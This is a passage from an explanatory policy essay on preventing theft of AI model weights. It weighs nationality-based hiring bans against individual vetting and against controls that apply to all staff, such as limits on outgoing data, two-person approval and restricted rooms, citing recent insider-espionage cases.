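| Ban, citizens carry out all of them | 2.5 | 0 | 298 excluded, no theft prevented |

Banning only a few high-risk nationalities excludes fewer innocent people for each theft prevented than banning all foreigners. Suppose 50 of the foreign nationals come from one hostile country and are twenty times as likely to steal as citizens. Replacing them with citizens would prevent 0.95 thefts and exclude 49 innocent people, or about 52 for each theft prevented. This is the best statistical argument for the narrower ban, but it depends on the hostile country not recruiting anyone else.

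An individual review of all 1,000 staff could do slightly better still. If reviewers caught half of the thieves and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of everyone else, they would exclude about 42 innocent people per theft prevented, assuming replacements pass the same review. They would need to catch only about 15 per cent of thieves to match the broad ban. No public study shows whether company reviewers can do even that, and there is reason for doubt because Ames passed polygraphs while he was spying.

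These ratios don't show how many exclusions are too many. Some governments might accept 199 lost jobs to prevent one theft if it would give an attacker a dangerous model. But they would first need to know that measures excluding fewer people couldn't prevent the same theft.

### Controls that apply to everyone

Model weights are unusually large for secrets, so a developer can slow their theft by limiting outgoing data. Suppose a model fills two terabytes and the developer limits outgoing data from the system that holds it to ten gigabytes a day. Copying the whole model would take 200 days, giving security staff time to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing data in this way. The limit works equally well against employees of any nationality and hackers using an employee's password. It does much less to protect a short training secret, which someone can memorise.

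Screening staff does not stop remote intrusions. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, the New York Times reported a year later. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes 38 ways of attacking weights, only some of which involve bribing or threatening staff. The study recommends keeping copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them.

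Spies can also watch employees from outside the company. Quinn reported charges against a Russian man accused of surveilling a defence company's staff (*U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*, 2026). A hostile intelligence service could use such surveillance to choose which employee to approach.

| Threat | Nationality ban | Review of ties and conduct | Controls on everyone |
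| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign employee copying files | Prevents it if the rule covers that person | Could find a second job or foreign payments | Copy limits slow it and logs reveal it |
| Citizen recruited for money | No effect | Could find debts or unexplained income | Copy limits slow it and logs reveal it |
| Employee photographing a screen | Prevents it only if the rule covers that person | Might find a motive | Secure rooms can exclude phones |
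| Applicant posing as an American | Fails if the documents are convincing | Interviews and record checks could expose it | Limits what the impostor can reach |
| Hacker with a stolen password | No effect | No effect | Copy limits and a second approver can block it |
| Rival training on a public model's answers | No effect | No effect on customers | Needs monitoring of customer accounts |

Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had already applied for jobs and that it expected more to try. An impostor with a convincing fake American passport would pass a U.S. citizenship check more easily than an honest Canadian.

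Logging often detects copying too late. Ding copied files for about a year, and prosecutors said routing them through the notes app helped him avoid immediate detection. Google's systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's transfers, but she allegedly still had files on her own devices.

Two-person approval stops an employee acting alone, but not two who cooperate. According to Ding's indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, making it look as if he was at work. The Ghandali sisters both worked at Google. A company should therefore choose the second approver itself and pick someone with no close connection to the first.

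Companies already apply some of these controls without regard to nationality. Constantin wrote that even senior vice-presidents at Meta need permission to visit the building that houses its most advanced AI laboratory, and that OpenAI has put some work areas behind turnstiles. Those barriers had gaps, since Alfozan allegedly got into an executive room he wasn't authorised to enter. OpenAI then installed a camera there, which recorded him checking behind the television. Strict controls, such as those in the SL5 draft, would also slow down safety researchers, but they would slow down a thief more, and nobody would lose a job because of their nationality.

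### Exclusion, individual review and openness

Dabbar wants to extend the weapons laboratories' ban on four nationalities to the Energy Department's other laboratories. Cotton and Lee asked the department why it lets Chinese nationals work there at all. After Alfozan's arrest, Palmer Luckey of the weapons maker Anduril and the investor Shaun Maguire argued that AI companies should focus on hiring US citizens. Supporters of exclusion can reasonably argue that case-by-case review can't detect a threat that nobody has made yet. A Chinese researcher may pass review honestly, and officials may visit the researcher's parents months later. Supporters can also point out that Ding got past the controls at Google, which has far more security staff than most AI developers.

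Khawam and Schnabel's tiered vetting is the most developed plan for individual review. Anna Puglisi of the Hoover Institution recommended to the Senate a similar "pre-check" that would speed up work with researchers who meet clear security standards. Their best reply to Dabbar is that his approach would exclude thousands of people without assessing them individually, and would still miss an American with gambling debts. Review can also continue after hiring, so that an employee whose parents receive a visit can report it. That only works if the employee can report the visit without losing their job, and under a strict nationality rule they would probably lose it.

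Graylin and Rosenwasser want American models to stay open to the world and doubt that denying access works. They argue that restrictions pushed China to build its own technology. On OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, Chinese open models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, called foreign hires a "national strategic asset" and proposed a faster route to citizenship. Citizenship would bring them under American law permanently, but it wouldn't remove any pressure on their relatives.

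Supporters of openness can also argue that excluding researchers helps rivals gain their knowledge. The United States revoked the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's security clearance in 1950 and let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led its missile development. Geraldine Richmond, another former Energy Department under secretary, warned the same Senate hearing that cutting laboratory jobs could make scientists easier for China to recruit.

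The OpenRouter figures support openness less than they appear to, because they measure which models people use. The best Chinese models are still months behind the American frontier, so Chinese developers would gain at least those months by stealing the newest American model. But a company can hire from anywhere and still let almost nobody copy the weights. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the few employees who must be able to move them. Reserving those jobs for citizens would hinder safety research relatively little, but a foreign intelligence service would then know which citizens to approach.
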